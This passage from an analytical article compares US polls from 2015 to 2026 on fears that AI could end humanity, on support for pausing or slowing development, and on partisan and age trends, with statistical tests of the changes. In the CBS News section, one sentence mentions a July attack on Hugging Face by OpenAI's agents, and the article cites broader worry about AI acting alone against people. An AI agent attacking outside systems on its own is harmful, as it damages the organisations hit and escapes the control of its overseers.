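In a discussion of the results, Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that voters see the worrying possibilities only in the abstract until AI affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Yank-Jacobs worries that this will take a crisis. Jain compared the situation to abortion. Polls already showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the court overturned the decision.

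The comparison with abortion works better for unemployment than for extinction. Voters could see the effects of the abortion ruling and then punish a party for it, but they couldn't respond to extinction after it happened. A smaller disaster or a convincing warning would have to make the risk matter more to them beforehand. The Argument finished interviewing more than three months before the widely publicized warnings of September 2026, so its 6% can't reflect any effect they had.

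The magazine's other evidence comes from the poll's questions about banning automation. Voters opposed bans in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that The Argument considers most exposed to AI. Few voters are software engineers, and only 8% of respondents used AI for coding, so their support for a ban there can hardly come from personal experience. The Argument suggests that people were responding to steady news coverage, and that many Americans had come to see coding as a path to a better life. If so, coverage can change opinion before people feel the effects themselves.

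Alternatively, many respondents may not really hold the belief they reported. A commenter on the article about coding doubted that 85% of people could have an opinion on such a niche question. The same doubt applies to extinction, which most people rarely have to think about. If so, respondents who call it "likely" are reacting quickly to a question that is new to them, and it isn't surprising that they don't rank AI among their top issues.

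The Yahoo/YouGov results give this reading some support. Almost everyone answered when "not sure" wasn't available, and at least some of those who expected destruction had just declined to say that AI would be mostly bad for humanity. The weak link between expecting extinction and ranking AI as a top issue would also make sense if many of the answers were casual, but a firm belief in a distant or unavoidable danger could produce the same result.

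If voters hold a real but remote belief, most of those who called extinction likely should say so again a month later, and a crisis should make them rank AI higher. If their answers are lightly held, many should change them in that time even if nothing happens. A pollster could test this by interviewing the same respondents twice or asking how sure they are. Both readings are probably true of some voters. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, said that the public is still forming its opinion of AI and that "nothing is stable".

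## Quinnipiac and CBS News, September 2026: different questions in the same month

At least five national polls asked Americans about the dangers of AI in less than three weeks of September 2026, so changes in opinion probably explain little of the difference between their results.

On September 30, two weeks after Politico published its 63% figure, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", as its release paraphrases the question. That includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people, and 2% had no opinion, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Quinnipiac very probably polled by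 telephone, since it normally does and it recorded an answer to another question that respondents had to volunteer. The margin of error for a simple random sample of 1,202 people is 2.8 points.

Opinion may have moved a little even within the month. Public First finished interviewing on September 15, when the warnings from AI companies were only days old. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). But general attitudes seem to have been steady. In the September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the 55% Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March.

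### Why 73% and 63% can both be right

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a ten-point gap. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 3.6 points, or 4.6 if weighting affected both as much as it affected Annenberg's survey.

The questions differ in ways that should make Quinnipiac's figure higher. Public First's 63% excluded people who thought the risk very small, but those people could still tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's "could potentially" is also as easy to accept as the "could" and "may" in Ipsos's 2023 statement. And something can threaten human survival without causing extinction, as nuclear weapons have for decades.

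Fewer people left Quinnipiac's question unanswered, too. The table pairs each Quinnipiac answer with the closest Public First answer. This pairing is a judgment, since nobody asked the same people both questions.

| Quinnipiac | Share | Public First | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 38% | Almost certain or significant risk | 37% |
| Somewhat concerned | 35% | Moderate risk | 26% |
| Not so concerned or not at all | 25% | Very small or no risk | 22% |
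| No opinion | 2% | No reported answer | about 15% |

The two polls are within 3 points of each other at the top and bottom of the scale. They differ mainly in the second row, where Quinnipiac is 9 points higher, and in the last row, where it is about 13 points lower. People without a firm view may therefore have told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat concerned" and given Public First no opinion. Leaving out the last row raises Quinnipiac's 73% to 74% (73 divided by 98). It also raises Public First's 63% to 74% if everyone in that poll's last row had no opinion. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that missing answers could account for most of the ten-point gap.

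Like many telephone pollsters, Quinnipiac left "don't know" out of the wording of its March questions, but that only partly explains why so few people declined to answer. In September, 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives, and 12% had none on whether people or AI agents were the greater worry. Respondents had to make a comparison to answer those questions, but for the survival question they only had to report how they felt, which nearly everyone could do.

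### "Very concerned" and "almost certain"

Quinnipiac's strongest answer was chosen by 38% of respondents, more than twice the 17% who chose Public First's, "almost certain." Someone who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20% would have good reason to be very concerned, but could not honestly call that outcome almost certain.

Concern questions don't always produce higher figures than likelihood questions. The strongest answers in YouGov's second poll of April 2023 were almost level (18% very concerned, 17% very likely). The labels on the answers probably matter more than the type of question. "Very likely" is a much weaker claim than "almost certain", and Public First also offered worried people "significant" just below the top answer. Quinnipiac offered only two concerned answers, so anyone who found "somewhat" too mild had to choose "very".

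### Misuse by people or AI acting alone

People who fear for human survival may be thinking of an AI system that escapes human control, or of people who use AI to design a disease. Quinnipiac asked respondents which kind of threat concerned them more. AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" was the choice of 52%, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

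At least 40% of respondents (73 − 33) were concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. They make up more than half of the 73% who were concerned about survival. Many of them may have been thinking of terrorists, hostile governments or reckless companies, which the survival question did not exclude. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

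But the 33% understates worry about autonomous AI, because it counts only people who ranked that danger first. In a CBS News poll published on September 18, which asked about the danger separately, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. If the two polls' respondents had similar views, at least one in six Americans (more than 50% minus 33%) worried about AI acting alone but did not consider it the greater danger.

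The CBS News result also doesn't measure concern about extinction, because "harm people" covers far milder outcomes, like an AI agent shutting down one hospital's computers. Some respondents may have been thinking of past events, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

A missing "not sure" option may also have enlarged the majority. When CBS News asked in May 2026 whether AI companies were trying to use the technology to give themselves more power, 78% said yes and 22% said no. The yes and no percentages for the other items in that question also add up to 100%. If the September question had the same format, people with no view had to pick a side.

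### A pause, a slowdown or neither

Public First had offered two choices on the future of AI development, and 48% preferred a pause while 31% preferred to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said companies should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

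If the two samples held the same views and everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would have chosen Public First's pause, the pause would need another 18 points to reach 48%. If all of those points came from people who wanted a slowdown, about four in ten of that group (18 of 47) would have chosen the pause, and the other 29 points would have gone to "continue" or to neither answer. A two-way question divides people who want a slowdown between two positions they don't hold, and the results don't show that this group exists.

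The wording may also have affected the results. Public First paired a pause with the claim that AI is already "good enough", which could appeal to people who are tired of new products but don't particularly fear disaster. Quinnipiac included a condition for ending the stop, which could attract people who would reject an indefinite one. The CBS News poll, like Quinnipiac's, found more support for a slowdown than for a stop.

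Two other polls included different questions about pace. Reuters reports that 55% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be bad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll released on October 8, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

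| Pollster | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |
| Quinnipiac | Slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing development would be good | 55% |
| Public First | Pause development, given a choice between that and continuing | 48% |
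| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |

An advocate could use the same poll in this table to claim that 86% of Americans accept slower AI development, or that only 30% want to stop it. The 86% is high because the question includes a benefit, independent safety standards, and mentions slower progress only as a possible downside. AP-NORC offered "about right", which is an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the pace of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% said neither good nor bad. Among those who took a side, 81% favored slowing down (55 divided by 68).

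Apart from the Public First poll, opposition to slower development varies less. It was 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, while 9% opposed safety standards in Quinnipiac's and 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. In the Public First poll, 31% wanted development to continue, but that group probably includes people who would have chosen a slowdown if they could. Few Americans seem to object to slower development, but support for a halt differs between polls.

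### Nearly the same question, eight points apart

Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both asked people to choose between safety and leadership in AI. Their questions are much more alike than the two on human survival, so they give a rough idea of how much results can differ when pollsters ask almost the same thing in the same month.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents thought it more important that the United States ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% that it keep a lead over other countries. Quinnipiac found 81% for safety and 14% for staying at the forefront of AI innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The eight-point gap between the safety figures is probably not due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is a little over 3 points before weighting.

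The difference may come from how the pollsters reached people. Safety is the more respectable answer, and some respondents may be more willing to give it to an interviewer than on a web page. A more obvious explanation is that Reuters/Ipsos mentioned other countries, since someone who cares little about innovation might still worry about China getting ahead, but the AP-NORC poll doesn't support this. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of its respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

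Whatever the cause, the results of two similar two-choice questions were eight points apart. So it is not surprising to find a ten-point gap, 73% to 63%, between questions that differ in subject, scale and treatment of missing answers.

### Party and trust in AI companies

The partisan gap also depended on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points. Days earlier, Public First had found a gap of only ten points between Harris and Trump voters on whether the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate.

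Part of the contrast may arise because the YouGov figures count only one answer, while Public First's 63% combines three. If many Republicans think the risks are serious but not *very* serious, counting both answers would narrow the gap. "AI risks" is also a broader subject, and people may have been thinking of jobs or the power of technology companies. Timing could matter too, because YouGov began interviewing four days after President Trump called the danger a hoax, and by then more Republicans would have heard about it. The parties seem closer on the pace of development, and Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about it as bipartisan.

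Some Americans appear to distrust the leaders of AI companies but still think their warnings are sincere. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders and another 29% had not so much. Yet about half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it. If the samples were alike, at least about a quarter of Americans (74 + 50 − 100 = 24) must hold both views. This is reasonable, because a person who believes that a chief executive really fears extinction may trust the executive less for continuing to build the technology.

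## YouGov's repeated question, 2023 to 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans at least nine times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The wording has hardly changed, so the results are the best direct evidence on whether concern about extinction has risen. The share who said they were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose to 45% by spring 2026. Concern has therefore risen clearly since late 2024, but not since April 2023.

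YouGov also reports that concern rose among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but stayed about the same among conservatives, at 45% and 44%.

### The series

YouGov asked the question in a one-day survey on April 3, 2023, and repeated it in the same format that November (YouGov, 2023). From 2024, it asked the question at the end of longer surveys about AI. The table includes results from YouGov (2024), two polls from YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 poll from YouGov (2026). It leaves out the second April 2023 poll, which also found 46%.

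| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Combined figure | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | 13% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | 11% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% | about 17% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% | – |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% | 15% |
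| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | – |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | 18% |

A dash marks a figure that YouGov's article on the poll omits. Like the combined figure, the share who were very concerned fell and then recovered, going from 19% to 14% to 18%.

More people were unsure in 2026 than in 2023, which slightly lowers the combined figure for 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned still fell and then recovered, from 53% in April 2023 to 43% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026.

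### Breaks in the series

The two 2023 polls in the table covered all adults, while the later ones covered adult citizens, which probably matters very little. YouGov also wrote "AI" in 2023 and "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 2025 and 2026, which is unlikely to have changed many answers.

The questions that came before this one in each survey are a bigger concern. In April 2023, respondents had just read about the open letter. In March 2025, they had rated their concern about 15 possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and job losses, and then said whether they knew anyone who had lost work because of AI.

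In spring 2026, the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published. It came right after questions about who is legally responsible when AI encourages people to harm themselves, and about whether respondents trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force (only 3% chose AI). Thinking about AI deciding whom to kill may make people more likely to worry about extinction, so some of the rise between 2025 and 2026 could be an order effect. The 2025 and 2026 surveys also included dozens of questions that YouGov did not report.

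Even so, the 2025 and 2026 polls are more like each other than the 2023 and 2024 polls are. In both, YouGov sampled the same population from the same panel, weighted the responses in nearly the same way, and asked about extinction after a list of other harms. The recovery is therefore easier to trust than the fall, which happened while YouGov was changing the format.

### Testing the changes

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. It equals the margin of error divided by 1.96, so a poll with a margin of 4 points has a standard error of about 2.04. To test a change between two polls, divide it by their combined standard error:

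change in standard errors = (later figure − earlier figure) / √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

If opinion had not moved, a result beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

YouGov (2025) reported the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June as an increase in concern. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the combined standard error is 2.9 points and the rise is 2.1 standard errors (6 / 2.9), slightly more than chance would usually produce. Because YouGov rounds to whole percentages, the true change between the samples could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points, or 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors. These two polls alone were weak evidence of a rise, but the 45% in the next poll makes it more convincing.

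The fall from 46% to 36% is much clearer. The April 2023 poll was very large, so its standard error was only about 0.45 percentage points, even after a rough allowance for weighting. The fall is 4.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two polls. Using the smaller April poll instead reduces this to about 3.5, which is still far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

### How the starting date changes the answer

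The next table uses the same test to compare the spring 2026 figure of 45%, which had a margin of error of 3.8 points, with every earlier figure in the series.

| Starting poll | Combined figure | Change to 45% | Standard errors | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | −1 | 0.5 | No |
| November 2023 | 43% | +2 | 0.8 | No |
| March 2024 | 39% | +6 | 2.1 | Barely |
| December 2024 | 36% | +9 | 3.2 | Yes |
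| March 2025 | 37% | +8 | 2.8 | Yes |
| June 2025 | 43% | +2 | 0.7 | No |

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen by a quarter since December 2024, from 36% to 45%, but is no higher than in April 2023. Both dates are unusual starting points for a comparison. YouGov ran the April 2023 poll twelve days after the open letter, when the subject was new and in the news. The December 2024 figure is the lowest in the series, and the lowest of several polls is usually low partly by chance, so measuring from it tends to exaggerate the rise.

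One way around this problem is to test all the polls together instead of picking two. For the five polls from March 2024 onwards, average the combined figures, see how far each one is from that average in standard errors, and add up the squares:

sum of ( (figure − average) / SE )² = 15

If opinion had stayed the same throughout, this sum would typically be about 4 and would reach 15 only about once in 200 tries. So opinion, or something about the surveys, changed after March 2024. But a straight line through all seven polls in the table falls by only half a point a year, because the dip and the recovery cancel out.

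The difference since April 2023 is −1 point, but given the margin of error it could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3. A small increase over the three years is possible, but a large one is not, at least in the answers as YouGov collected them.

### What September 2026 adds

YouGov's summary of its September 2026 results gives figures only for liberals (61% concerned) and conservatives (44%), but these allow a rough estimate for the whole country. If 30% of adults are liberals, 35% are conservatives and 35% are moderates or unsure of their ideology, the first two groups contribute 34 points to the national figure (0.30 × 61 + 0.35 × 44). The national figure would then be 47% if 38% of the remaining adults were concerned, and 51% if half were.

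Either result would be well above the 36% of December 2024. The September figure would have to be about 51% to differ from April 2023 by more than chance, assuming a 4-point margin of error. The comparison with April 2023 therefore depends on the people in the middle.

The summary gives no interview dates either. If YouGov interviewed people after September 7, they had probably heard the resigning Anthropic researcher's warning, and their answers might partly reflect a temporary burst of news.

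### Who accounts for the dip

Much of the fall after 2023 came from young adults. The second poll of April 2023, like the later ones, published results by age.

| Group | April 2023 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 27% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| All adult citizens | 46% | 37% | 45% |

Concern among under-30s fell by 33 points between the first two polls. Under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, so they account for nearly 7 points (0.2 × 33) of the 9-point national fall. Concern did not fall among people aged 65 and over.

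Young people may have become less afraid as AI grew familiar. But they are also the group most likely to give insincere answers in opt-in surveys, and YouGov tightened its checks after a failure in December 2023. If those checks removed respondents who had been claiming to worry about everything, part of the fall came from better screening rather than a change of opinion. Concern among under-30s has since rebounded sharply on the same panel, which suggests that their answers remain volatile for other reasons, though each group has only 200 to 300 people.

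If the true figure for under-30s in April 2023 had been 43%, as in spring 2026, the national figure would have been about 43% instead of 46%. A rise from there to 45% could still be due to chance. Among the oldest group, however, concern rose by 14 points over the three years, slightly more than chance would explain, so there may have been a real increase among older Americans despite the flat national figure.

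### Why concern fell and recovered

News coverage is a plausible explanation for the high figures of 2023. The open letter and the extinction statement made the subject prominent that spring, and concern declined as they faded from the news. General dislike of AI explains this period less well. YouGov reports that 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in June 2023, just after concern about extinction peaked. That share had hardly changed by March 2024, when concern about extinction had fallen to 39%.

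The recovery looks different, because opinion of AI worsened at the same time. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in spring 2026. Over the same period, concern about extinction rose from 36% to 37%, 43% and then 45%. People who have come to dislike a technology may answer any question about it more negatively, including one on extinction.

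But the change varied by harm. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share of people very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57%, and the share very concerned about AI worsening mental health problems rose from 33% to 43%. The share very concerned about job losses fell slightly, from 48% to 45%. These comparisons are inexact because in 2026 YouGov showed each respondent only ten of the fifteen harms, but if people had become more negative about AI in general, concern about jobs should have risen too. The increase in concern about oversight is consistent with more people fearing a loss of control of AI.

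The share of respondents who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% in spring 2026, while concern about extinction rose by 8 points. The increased concern therefore does not seem to come from a growing belief that AI will surpass human intelligence. Respondents may be thinking of what people or companies will do with AI, or of systems that are dangerous without being especially intelligent.

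Greater use of AI explains little of the trend in concern. The share of Americans using AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% in March 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, but concern did not keep falling, as it should have if familiarity calmed people. In December 2024, YouGov also found more concern about extinction among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among all respondents (36%).

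### "A technology" is a different question

From February 18 to March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In total, 41% were concerned, with 14% very and 26% somewhat concerned (the two add up to 41% before rounding). The outcome and the answers are so similar to those in the series that this figure could easily be mistaken for a part of it, falling between June 2025 and spring 2026.

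Adding the 41% to the series would be a mistake, because it would create a dip that may never have happened. "A technology" includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so logically at least as many people should worry about it as about AI alone. But the 41% was 4 points lower than the figure for AI a month later. The gap is 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. It could also have arisen because naming a specific threat brings it to mind, as seems to have happened in April 2023.

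YouGov itself seems to have compared answers to two different questions in this way when reporting views of AI's effect on society. In March 2024 it compared the 35% who had seen the effect as negative in June 2023 with 42% "today". But the June question was about the overall effects of several technologies, while the 42% came from a question about what AI's effects *will* be. The YouGov (2024) tables show that the later survey also asked about the overall effects of the internet, smartphones and AI, and 36% called AI's negative. This appears to be the repeated question, so the increase was 1 point rather than 7.

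### Parties rose together, then ideologies split

In the spring of 2026, there was still little sign of a partisan divide over extinction.

| Group | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |
| Harris voters | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Trump voters | 38% | 47% | +9 |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties. Each increase is larger than expected from chance, at roughly 2.9 standard errors for Democrats and 2.5 for Republicans. The 4-point gap between the parties in 2026 could be due to chance.

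By September, liberals were 17 points more concerned than conservatives. The summary does not give the group sizes, but if each group had about 300 people in both years, the 19-point rise among liberals would be about 3.6 standard errors. The 1-point fall among conservatives is not evidence of a change.

The split may predate the summer. The spring figure is by party and the later ones are by ideology, and many Democrats do not call themselves liberal. Suppose that six in ten Democrats were liberals, 61% of whom were concerned, and the rest were moderates or conservatives, 39% of whom were concerned. The figure for all Democrats would then be 52%, which is what YouGov found in spring. The liberal figure may therefore have been near 61% already, but YouGov would need to publish its spring results by ideology to confirm this.

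Other evidence suggests that the split is recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 people to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. A sample of 403 could easily miss a modest gap, but probably not one of 17 points. That same month, Yahoo and YouGov found Republicans more likely than Democrats to expect AI to destroy humanity.

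The gap between the parties' voters reversed from the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll to the September 2026 Public First poll, which points the same way, although the two polls asked different questions.

### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

President Trump's "hoax" post of September 14 may have widened the party gap on whether AI risks are "very serious", which YouGov measured a few days later. Partisanship explains the longer trend less easily, because Trump had already been president for more than a year by spring 2026, and Republican concern about extinction had risen almost as much as Democratic concern. If the September interviews on extinction took place before the 14th, the "hoax" post cannot have affected them.

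Liberals may also have become more hostile to AI for other reasons, and that hostility may have influenced their answers about extinction. In the survey on technology in general, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about its effect on the environment (75% to 39%) and on economic inequality (70% to 44%). The gap on extinction was much smaller (46% to 37%). As data centers and the wealth of AI companies became bigger political issues, liberals had more reasons than conservatives to turn against AI. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested whether the people who changed their minds about extinction were the ones who objected to AI for these reasons.

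How often people use AI fits this too. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). Lack of contact with AI evidently doesn't explain liberals' wariness. Some may have tried it and disliked it, while others may avoid it because they already thought it harmful, and a single survey can't separate the two. YouGov keeps a standing panel, so it could learn more by asking the same people about extinction again and seeing who had changed their minds and which of their other answers had changed.

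## Other repeated questions about worry over AI, 2015 to 2026

YouGov's extinction series comes from one opt-in panel, and its format changed after 2023. Repeated questions from other pollsters can show whether worry among their respondents also fell until late 2024 and then recovered. Few of these questions are about extinction, and most are about AI's effect on society or daily life. Worry on those has generally grown since 2021, though at different times and in different age groups.

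### Monmouth: worry rose before the 2023 warnings

In the oldest comparison, Monmouth University telephoned random samples of adults in 2015 and 2023 and asked both groups how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

| Answer | March 30–April 2, 2015 | January 26–30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
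| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Very or somewhat worried | 44% | 55% |

Monmouth's stated margins of error are 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, but only the second allows for weighting. For 805 people the simple formula gives 3.5 points, so weighting multiplied the 2023 margin by about 1.65. Applying the same multiplier to 2015 gives 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference is then

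√( 5.7² + 5.1² ) = 7.6

The 11-point rise is larger than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The second poll took place about two months after the release of ChatGPT and two months before the open letter calling for a pause. Worry about extinction had therefore grown before the best-known warnings. With only two polls, we can't tell whether it grew gradually over eight years or suddenly after ChatGPT. The share of adults who had heard a lot about recent AI developments rose from 12% to 35%, but in both years those who had heard a lot were about as worried as everyone else, so greater awareness doesn't obviously explain the change.

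Other opinions of AI hardly changed. The share expecting AI to do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share expecting it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Fear of extinction can therefore rise while general opinion stays the same.

An order effect could have produced some of this contrast. In 2023 Monmouth University added questions about ChatGPT, cheating at school and a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. These came after the questions on harm and jobs, which showed no change, and before the one on extinction. But respondents also rated several uses of AI after most of the new questions, and their views of robotic nurses, nuclear plant monitoring and coal mining barely changed. Opposition to armed drones that choose which buildings to attack rose from 54% to 63%. This pattern looks more like growing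 fear of dangerous machines than a general turn against AI caused by the new questions.

### AIMS: a rise in perceived threat from 2021 to 2023

The Sentience Institute, a research group, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In each wave, respondents say whether they agree that robots or AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the United States and to future generations. Agreement about future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in 2023, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The word "may" and people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflate both figures, but they should affect the two years about equally and so should not explain the rise.

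*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results between the two years. It used a stricter test than usual to allow for the number of comparisons, because about five of the 93 would appear to change by chance alone at the usual threshold. Nine changes passed the stricter test, including the rise in the average of the three threat statements. The 2023 interviews took place in April and May, during the first wave of publicity about extinction, and the researchers suggest that media coverage may have contributed.

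None of the three statements mentions extinction. A separate AIMS survey of 1,099 adults in May to July 2023 asked about it, and 47.9% of those with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The institute described that survey as a one-time supplement, so the figure cannot show a trend. The supplement also repeated YouGov's concern question from April 3, and *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports slightly more concern than the 46% YouGov had found. YouGov's high starting point was therefore not limited to its own panel or to the days just after the open letter.

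A third wave, in November and December 2024, coincided with the lowest point in YouGov's series. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences. Support had been 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023, apparently on the same question. Caution about sentient AI seems to have kept growing while concern about extinction fell, though people could support the ban for reasons unrelated to human safety.

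In the 2024 wave, the researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 people from the Prolific panel. These respondents differed from the standard sample on 82% of the items and saw less threat from AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. A pollster who switched to or from Prolific between two polls could therefore report a change in opinion that never happened. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), the institute ran another wave in 2025, which could extend the series.

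### General worry since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked people every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table compares its results with three shorter series.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
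| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Rethink Priorities: worry a fair amount or more | – | – | 28% | – | 44% | – |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |

The Pew figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then leveled off. The most recent survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pew recruits its panel randomly, which makes this the strongest long-running series on general worry.

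The Bentley-Gallup results, from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), look more like YouGov's. They fell by 9 points and then rose by 8. Some of the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's "more harm" share between April 2025 and March 2026 came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Among those who chose a side, the "more harm" share rose from 54% to 62%.

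Rethink Priorities repeated its question about worry in daily life in early 2025, with about 5,600 respondents. 37% worried only a little and 19% not at all. The other 44% worried a fair amount or more, up from 28% in April 2023. Rethink Priorities calls the rise modest, based on a 59% chance that a random person from the later survey reports more worry than a random person from the earlier one, with ties counted as half. No change would give 50%. The April 2023 respondents came from Prolific, so if the later ones came from somewhere else, part of the rise could be due to the switch.

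### Young adults changed most

Pew's flat total since 2023 hides large changes that cancel out.

| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. It is fair to say that Americans overall have stopped becoming more worried, but that does not describe either age group.

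Gallup found the same shift among the young, whose "more harm" share rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The fall in its national figure from 2023 to 2025 must therefore have come entirely from older people. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else dropped from about 42% to 30%. In YouGov's series, concern about extinction fell sharply among the young over that period and rose slightly in the oldest group. The two national series have a similar shape, but the changes by age behind them were opposite, so the Bentley-Gallup results do little to confirm YouGov's dip.

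The Pew results add to the doubts about YouGov's early figures for young adults. In April 2023, YouGov found twice as much concern among under-30s as among people 65 and over, but in Pew's random sample that year, under-30s were the least concerned group. The questions differ, and someone could be excited about AI and still fear extinction. Still, if young adults were unusually afraid of AI, at least some of that fear should also appear in their answers to Pew.

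### Why these series disagree

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so it can miss a change in the strength of either. Someone who was mildly concerned and not excited in 2023, and is terrified in 2026, would give the same answer both times. So would someone who answered "equally" and whose concern and excitement have both doubled. Rethink Priorities used a graded scale and found a modest rise in worry between 2023 and 2025, while Pew's total fell by 2 points. The "more harm than good" questions have the same limitation, because they don't measure how strongly people hold that view.

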